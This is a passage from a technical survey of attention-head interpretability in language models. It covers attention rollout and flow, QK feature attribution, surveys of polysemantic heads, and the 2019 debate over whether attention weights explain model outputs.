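In GPT-style models, the vectors at some positions lose information about their own token in the early layers. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the token at a position and its neighbours from that position's vector. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the first layers. They think the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the whole word.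 For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". If they are right, a later head that attends to "astern" is probably reading information about "northeastern".

A theorem seems to contradict this. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard GPT-style models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, so in principle that one vector identifies the entire prompt. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

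But the theorem applies to any difference, however small, while the classifiers of Feucht and colleagues detect only information in a simple linear form. A fragment such as "astern" can be hard to read from a vector even when that vector differs from all others. The theorem also implies that nearly every later position "contains information about" an earlier word, so saying this of any one position is almost trivial. It is more useful to ask whether later layers use the information, which patching experiments like the one on commas can answer.

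### Attention rollout and attention flow

Since positions mix, a researcher may want to trace a late head's attention back to the words of the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do so from attention weights alone. Both average the patterns of all the heads in a layer into one table A, then mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward:

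Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Attention rollout multiplies these tables, from the layer of interest down to the first:

R = Â_n Â_(n−1) … Â_1

Each entry of R sums the weights of all paths from an input token to a later position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Take the text "Terrible. Overall" as three tokens in a two-layer model, with invented weights. In layer 1 the full stop attends mostly to "Terrible", and in layer 2 "Overall" attends mostly to the full stop:

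| Layer and query position | Weights on "Terrible", ".", "Overall" | After mixing with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "." | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, "Overall" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, "Overall" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |

"Terrible" can reach "Overall" by three paths: straight across in layer 2, by way of the full stop, or straight across in layer 1. Rollout adds them up:

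0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265

More than half of this comes through the full stop. Attention flow uses the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and calculates the most that could flow between a position and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, so the three paths carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1:

| Input token | Layer 2 weight | Rollout | Flow |
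|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.10 | 0.265 | 0.55 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.295 | 0.50 |
| Overall | 0.10 | 0.440 | 0.55 |

The flow values do not sum to 1 because each is calculated separately. Flow tends to give similar values to a group of important tokens, while rollout is more selective.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, where there are no earlier layers to trace back through, raw attention did better, at 0.69 against 0.32 for rollout and flow.

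The gain hardly carried over to a language model. In the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients estimate how sensitive the output is to each word.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, showed what rollout was missing. They used BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks, again with gradients for comparison, and added the missing parts of the layer step by step:

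| What each layer's table is based on | Sentiment | Textual inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half identity (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors, half identity | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, with the actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both layer normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

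The second row applies the length weighting described earlier. The third replaces the assumption that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) tested that assumption on BERT and RoBERTa and found that positions keep much more of their own vector than they mix in from others. The collapse in the fourth row shows that a partial correction can be worse than none. Gradients also only approximate importance, so a correlation of 0.77 with them does not prove that the scores are right.

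Even the best version leaves out most of what the MLP layers do. Rollout and flow also ignore cancellation, because attention weights are never negative. In the name task, L9H9 and L10H7 both attend to "Mary", but L9H9 raises the "Mary" logit and L10H7 lowers it. Rollout gives "Mary" more credit for both.

GPT-style models pose a further problem because they use a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema used models without one and warned that the mask would bias both methods toward early tokens. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose every later position gives the first token 60% of its attention in each of 12 layers. After mixing with the identity, 70% of the weight stays elsewhere at each layer, so only about 1.4% (0.7^12) remains elsewhere after all 12. Rollout would attribute almost 99% of the last position's content to the first token, although a sink usually contributes very little.

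Later methods trace vectors instead of attention weights. According to the summary in *NormXLogit* (2024), DecompX approximates the MLP's non-linear function to follow each token's contribution through the whole model. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how the other positions change. Plain rollout is still used, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accurately describes it as a summary of how attention could spread information, not a record of how the model's vectors changed.

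### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Rollout takes the attention weights as given. To explain why a head attended to a position, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025) split the attention score for one pair of positions into interpretable parts, a method they call QK attribution.

It needs a way to write the residual stream as a sum of meaningful pieces. Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This is a second network that rebuilds each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them. The residual stream at position i becomes:

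x_i = Σ_m a_m(i) f_m + b + e_i

Here f_m is the direction of feature m, a_m(i) is how active it is at position i, b is a constant, and e_i is the error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The attention score is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d, as before. Writing both x_i and x_j as sums and multiplying out gives:

s_ij = 1/√d · Σ_m Σ_n a_m(i) a_n(j) (f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_n) + terms with b or e

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. The term is positive if the pair raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The terms add up to the full score if we treat the layer normalization divisor as fixed.

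The name task shows how to read the result. Suppose that L9H9's score from the final "to" to the first "John" splits as follows. The numbers and features are invented, but they follow the finding that the model mainly avoids the repeated name by its position:

| Feature at "to" ↓ Feature at "John" → | A person's name | First name in the text | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
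| Avoid the first name | −0.1 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The total for "John" is 1.3. Suppose that for "Mary", the second name in the text, the middle column is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other columns are the same. The total is then 4.0, and "Mary" gets about 15 times as much attention as "John". The −2.5 in the middle column for "John" accounts for nearly all of the difference between the totals.

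Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In one example, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The heads that attend to "Sally" matched on whether the token was a name and whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

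They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Later heads had probably been compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when the question has "red" instead. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to compute "yellow" first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

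### A rhyme and an unrelated "a"

Such attributions are more useful when a researcher can compute them while browsing. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, presents an interactive tool for this. The tool plots all of a model's heads by scores such as the induction score, shows the texts from a large dataset on which a chosen head is most active, and runs QK attribution on any pair of tokens. A matching OV attribution shows which features make up what the head copies. Anthropic has released the interface but not every function, and a public demo includes all the heads of Gemma 3 1B.

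One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku looked like an induction head with an odd exception. In a poem, it attended strongly from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The top pair in the QK attribution was a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. This head matches on the same sound, rather than on the same token as a literal induction head does.

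On the OV side, the head acted like any induction head and copied what followed the rhyming word. A feature for "this token is a line break" at the attended position led to a feature for "a line break comes next" at "gleam".

The second case is harder to see from the tokens. A head in the middle of the model often attended from one place name to another. In one text, though, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, and nothing about the word "a" explains that weight.

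Other texts suggested that the head picks out an item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, when only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's weights give a country's own cities low attention scores. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (on a scale from −1 to 1). After the head turns them into queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries. The softmax therefore shifts attention from the country's own cities to the remaining positions.

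In the "Ivory" text, the largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues searched for a head that attended from "a" to that name and found one in an earlier layer, which wrote the Zambia features at "a". This is K-composition, because the later head's key at "a" used information that the earlier head had moved there from "Chikumbuso".

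If the head responds to a mismatch, naming Zambia at the query position should remove the mismatch. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, cut it to 0.10. With the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must have contributed. The swaps test only the query side. Removing the Zambia features from "a" would test the key side more directly.

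### What QK attribution leaves unexplained

The method explains an attention score, but a head's attention depends on how that score compares with all the others in its row. In the invented example, the largest term in the score for "John" was 3.0, because "John" is a name and a name comes next. "Mary" has the same term, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the negative ones that made a head attend less to its other options. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher, and that looking at one pair of positions at a time would never reveal this.

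The error terms are another gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, some heads attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. This doesn't explain how the model knows which answer is correct. Kamath and colleagues tried to trace the feature further, but most of what reached it from other positions was in the error terms, the part that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

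Position is also a problem because, in models with rotary position embedding, part of the attention score depends on the distance between tokens, which isn't in the residual stream. The formula can include the rotation, but Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position in their case studies. If a text mentioned two aunts, their explanation would not show why the model attended to the more recent one.

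*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a newer method that looks for small parts of a head's query and key space corresponding to a particular property, such as a word's category or which items in a text go together, without using a general dictionary of features. The method found such parts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and the paper uses them to split attention scores. Like QK attribution, the method explains the scores before the softmax, so the competition between positions still needs a separate explanation.

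## How one head behaves across ordinary text

On the name task, L10H7 in GPT-2 small is a negative name mover, but sentences about two people and a gift are a tiny part of ordinary text. The head's broader job, copy suppression, became clear only when McDougall and colleagues started from web text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely.

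A name based on one task can mislead, because the head may do something more general, as L10H7 does, or several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Either way, removing the head to change the model's behavior on that task will probably change other predictions too.

### Surveying a head

To find out what else a head does, researchers run the model on a large and varied sample of text and summarise the head's behaviour. HeadVis, the tool from the previous section, does most of this in advance. According to its published code and the accompanying paper by Luger and colleagues, a survey has three main parts:

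1. Examples. The software sorts texts into ten groups by the head's largest attention weight and shows some from each group. It ignores the first row and column of every pattern, where the weights are often large whatever the text says.
2. Average weights by token. It lists the tokens from which the head attends most strongly, and the tokens that receive the most attention.
3. Clusters. It takes the pairs of positions where the head moves the longest vectors, and collects the query, key and output vectors for each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these vectors vary most, so that a researcher can plot them.

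Separate clusters in the plots suggest that the head does separate jobs. Luger and colleagues treat this only as a hint, because the directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention scores. Two jobs may also differ only in directions that the plots don't show.

Surveys of this kind are now easy to look up. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced in June that Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models. All the pages use text from one dataset, the Pile, so they may not show behaviour that this dataset rarely triggers.

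### The line-width head

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track the current line's length and the maximum length allowed. One early head attends from a line break to an earlier line break and, using the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer, computes the width of the line.

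When Luger and colleagues surveyed this "line width" head, they found two more behaviours:

| Behaviour | Query token | Key token |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | An earlier line break |
| Split years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and also splits many long words. The three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at, and they formed distinct clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. A more direct test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but have not run it.

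When Luger and colleagues kept one prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had shown this limit. On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a simple rule that covers all years from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues do not explain why the strong attention stops after 1986.

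A survey could easily miss this. Text that mentions 1776 or 1850 fits both the simple rule and the true one. The two rules differ only for 1987 to 1999, where the head barely responds, so a list of its strongest examples would leave those years out. The sweep revealed the difference because it included inputs on which the simple rule predicts a response but the head barely responds.

### The answer-selection head

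The second head comes from the middle of the same model. Earlier work at Anthropic found that it attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies that option's label. In the survey, however, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, so it would be surprising if a whole head were used only for them.

The methods that worked on the line-width head were little help here. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues therefore ran QK and OV attribution on examples from ordinary text, including a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the head copied the content stored at the attended position, much as an induction head does. It chose that position by matching a key-side feature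 that marked some content as relevant with a query-side feature that indicated the model was about to produce matching content. They concluded that "answer selection" is one case of a broader behavior, in which the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

But the features were different in each example. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general job or many separate jobs that follow the same template.

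The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and checked which other features ended up pointing in a similar direction. Most of them also mark content as relevant. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the head's weights bring them together, which suggests that the head does a single job. The query side gave the same result. When the researchers ran the same check on a year feature in the line-width head, the closest matches were all about years, as one would expect if the year-related job is separate from the other two.

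Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The lack of a precise description seems the more serious problem. "Attends to relevant content" would fit many useful heads, so the fact that every example so far agrees with it is weak evidence. A testable description would also have to predict where the head does not attend.

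### How common multi-purpose heads are

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the mixtures of values from all 12 heads joined into one long vector. Each feature's direction d is then also a row of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

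share of head k in feature i = |d_(i,k)| / Σ_m |d_(i,m)|

For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares by hand. The 90% therefore depends on human judgement about which features are unrelated, and this can be hard to judge. For example, features for quiz answers and for sentiment look unrelated to a person, but the answer-selection head may treat them alike, so the true figure could be lower.

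Other evidence comes from heads that researchers first identified by a single behaviour. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters by checking whether a head's OV circuit favours the next item in a sequence. The strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0, also helps with acronyms, copying, and predicting numbers greater than an earlier one.

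*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched the weights of several models for 20 relations in four categories, such as factual knowledge and translation. Heads often implemented several relations, sometimes from different categories, but in Llama 3.1 8B only 11% covered more than one category. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that a few heads in translation models were "general-purpose", meaning they were useful across different languages and grammatical problems.

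These studies mostly show what a head can do, not whether the model needs each of its jobs. A test on L1H4, a head in a four-layer attention-only model, is more direct. Researchers forced the head to attend to the start token at one position and measured how often the model still ranked the expected token first:

| What the head was doing | Normal run | Attention forced to the start token |
|---|---|---|
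| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Matching a line's indentation to an earlier, deeper one | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the previous token | 100% | 80% |

All three jobs mattered, though the prompts were templates built to bring out each behaviour.

Luger and colleagues explain why one head can do several jobs without making its output ambiguous to later layers. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 independent directions, so it can use different ones for different jobs. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the output of other neurons to distinguish them.

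### One function shared by several heads

Conversely, several heads can share one behavior. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. The model's clearest previous-token head, L1H1, puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the same layer also attend to that token.

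One method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any one token. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, together raised the attention scores of recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

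The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is active at punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "and". Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a different range in each head. L1H1 also takes part in this, so it has at least two functions, both shared with other heads. The heads seem to read largely different parts of the residual stream, perhaps because together they can move more information than one head could, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

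Luger and colleagues are looking for a stronger case, in which each head is hard to interpret alone and the function becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They suspect this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The previous-token mechanism probably doesn't qualify, since L1H1 is quite easy to interpret by itself.

Small artificial models show that the stronger case is possible. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) trained transformers on sequences for which the correct computation can be calculated in advance. In some models, each head handled one part of the computation. In others, the heads shared the parts, and single heads looked uninterpretable even though their combined output exactly matched the theoretical prediction.

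*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* suggests one reason several attention heads might share a task. What a head copies from a position depends only on that position, but the task may require the copied information to depend on other tokens too. Several heads can achieve this by attending to different tokens and partly cancelling or reinforcing each other's output.

### Reading millions of patterns with an image model

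Surveying one head by hand takes hours, and a large model has thousands of heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as greyscale images and trained an image model on them, which they called AP-MAE ("attention pattern masked autoencoder").

The patterns came from three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code and have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. Each input was 256 tokens of Java. AP-MAE learned to fill in patterns with half of their squares hidden, using 72 million patterns in all. The researchers first took the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise a few very large weights, such as those on attention sinks, dominated training. On patterns from a StarCoder2 model that AP-MAE had not trained on, its error was up to 40% higher.

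They then used AP-MAE to predict whether a completion would be correct:

1. They chose ten kinds of completion, such as variable names, closing brackets and line endings. For each, they collected 10,000 cases, half of which the model had completed correctly.
2. AP-MAE turned every pattern into a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering program sorted each head's patterns into groups.
3. A classifier received only the group that each head's pattern fell into, and predicted whether the completion was right.

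The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on line endings, at just over 70% for the largest model. It reached only 55% to 60% for variable names and for text in quotation marks, about the same as for randomly chosen gaps in the code.

So attention patterns contain some information about whether a completion will be right, but this doesn't show that they cause the result. In a file that repeats the same few lines, for example, induction heads produce clear stripes and the next token is also easy to predict. A classifier could learn that stripes go with correct answers even on tasks where those heads contribute nothing. Katzy and colleagues also did not compare their classifier with a simpler signal, the probability the model gives to its answer.

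AP-MAE also takes only the shape of a pattern as input, not the tokens. The line-width head puts weight on the token just before the query for both split years and split words, so an image model would have little to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues separated them by looking at the tokens and the vectors.

### Removing the heads that predict success

Katzy and colleagues next tested the heads that mattered most to the classifier. They ranked heads by how strongly their patterns pushed the classifier's prediction towards "correct" or "incorrect", then zeroed more and more of them on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

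Removing a small number of heads improved the results. The largest net gain was 271 correct completions out of 2,000, or 13.6%, for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. For text in quotation marks, the largest gain was 112 completions.

These gains come from a sample in which the model was wrong half the time. Suppose the net gain of 271 correct completions came from fixing 300 wrong ones and spoiling 29 right ones (the split is invented). If the model were normally right 90% of the time, the same rates would fix 3.0% of all completions and spoil 2.6%, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points. The 13.6% is also the best result from many combinations of task, model and number of heads.

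Accuracy rose after removing heads linked to incorrect completions, as expected if those heads lowered it. But it also rose after removing heads linked to correct completions, and it should have fallen if their patterns had been producing the right answers. Researchers therefore can't use the classifier's ranking to determine whether a head helps or hurts accuracy.

Removing too many of the highly ranked heads made every correct completion wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. In the smallest model, this happened for line endings after removing 400 of the heads linked to correct completions, or 200 of those linked to incorrect ones. Removing random heads, or heads that the classifier barely used, made performance decline gradually instead. This contrast suggests that the ranking picks out heads that matter, although zeroing hundreds of heads is a very unnatural intervention.

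Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so that removing a few heads settles the competition and removing many destroys the last working circuit. They say this explanation needs more research, and that their method finds patterns without explaining mechanisms. They recommend the method as a low-compute way to choose which heads to study in detail.

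## The dispute over attention as an explanation

The classifier in the last section used attention patterns to predict whether a completion would be correct. People more often use attention weights to explain an answer. They colour the words of a film review by weight, see that "waste" is the darkest, and conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of that word. Researchers debated whether this conclusion is justified in three 2019 papers, and the debate has continued.

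### Two claims about attention weights

The weaker claim is that attention weights show where a head reads from. This is true by definition, since a position with a weight of zero adds nothing to the head's output.

The dispute is over whether attention weights show which inputs the model's output depended on. If they do, removing the words with large weights should change the output more than removing other words. A large weight doesn't guarantee this, because the weighted vector may be short or hold information from other words, and later parts of the model may ignore or cancel what the head copied.

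The 2019 papers tested the disputed claim mainly on recurrent networks, which were common in text classification before transformers replaced them. A bidirectional LSTM, the usual kind, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight α_t, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum:

h = Σ_t α_t h_t

probability of "positive" = σ(θ · h)

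Here θ is a learned vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each text has one row of weights, so there is no head or layer to choose. This seems a favourable case for attention as an explanation, since all the information the classifier receives about the text passes through those weights.

### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first, leave-one-out, is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The second is the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed.

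They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Ties aside, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings put 70% of all pairs of words in the same order. The table gives averages for some of their tasks, as ranges where the classes differ:

| Task | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No context: attention and gradients |
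|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much higher for this model, which suggests that the recurrent network causes most of the disagreement. The recurrent network's vector at "waste" may contain information from the whole review, but the heat map shows the vector's entire weight on "waste".

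Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words could lower τ. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention on almost every task. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might still pick out the same few top words as the other measures. They also did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as true measures of importance.

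### What alternative weights show

In their second experiment, they kept the trained model and word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times. Then they searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

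Jain and Wallace often found adversarial attention weights that barely changed the model's prediction. In one negative film review, the model had put a large weight on "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The probability stayed at 0.01 when the adversarial weights favoured "was" instead. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading, since "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

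But other weights can give the same output even when the actual weights matter. Let z_t = θ · h_t be the score that the classifier would give to word t alone. These are two invented models reading a three-word text:

| | Scores z | Output with weights ½, ½, 0 | Output with weights 0, 0, 1 | Output with weights 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −8, 0, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Model B | −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

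Suppose both models use the weights ½, ½, 0. An adversarial search would find 0, 0, 1 for both, which is as different from the original as weights can be. The search would give this same result even though the weights matter a great deal in model A and are idle in model B, where no choice of weights changes anything.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made a similar objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. An average review in the film dataset has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights while keeping only one number, the model's output, constant. In their view, attention offers one explanation of the output, and finding another doesn't make it false. They also objected that the search changes the weights separately from the part of the model that computes them, so nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the adversarial weights.

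Random shuffling is a better test of whether the weights affect the output, since it would usually change model A's output and never model B's. Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly changed the output. For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because probabilities near 0 change little even when the odds change considerably. Going from 0.01 to 0.016 multiplies the odds of "positive" by 1.6. Comparing logits would have avoided this problem.

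The diabetes task was an exception to both results. When the model had found diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, are enough to determine the answer.

### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights identify the important vectors entering the attention layer, a less demanding standard than identifying important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again.

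The tasks were to sort texts into five or ten classes, such as star ratings or question topics. In one group of models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. On questions from Yahoo Answers, erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed the model's decision in 8.7% of cases where erasing the random one did not, and the reverse happened in 1.3% of cases. In about 90% of cases neither erasure changed the decision, even though the texts average only six sentences.

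This doesn't show that the top sentence contributed nothing. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Deleting one then has little effect, much as removing a single name mover head from GPT-2 small does.

Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items in order, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared attention with a random order and with the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. Attention usually needed fewer erasures than the random order. But in every model that mixed context into its vectors, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer erasures than attention were at least 1.6 times as numerous as those on which attention needed fewer. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often worked slightly better still. The survey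 *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that combining gradients with attention generally explains outputs better than attention alone.

The amount of context in each vector made a large difference here too. With a recurrent network in front of the attention layer, the decision often changed only after a large share of the items had been erased. It took fewer erasures when each vector held information only from a few neighbouring words, and far fewer when it held none from other words. In that last case, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

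### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out. But they disputed the alternative-weights experiment and proposed four tests on the same kind of LSTM and several of the same datasets.

In the first, they trained the model with all attention weights equal. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital notes about diabetes. They argued that finding other weights that work is unsurprising when a model doesn't need attention, so they dropped the two news datasets. This is fair if the question is whether attention can ever explain a model's output, but someone reading a heat map from the news classifier is still being misled. Retraining also shows what the task requires, which may differ from what the original model used.

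The second test measured how much the attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, using eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights stayed surprisingly similar. On notes about patients without diabetes they varied widely, so the adversarial weights for those notes were less unusual than they had seemed.

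In the third test, they gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The fourth test supplied the weights in the last row, as explained below. The table shows F1 scores:

| Weights used by the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
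| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights worked better than those the simpler model learned on its own, so they must carry information about which words matter for the task.

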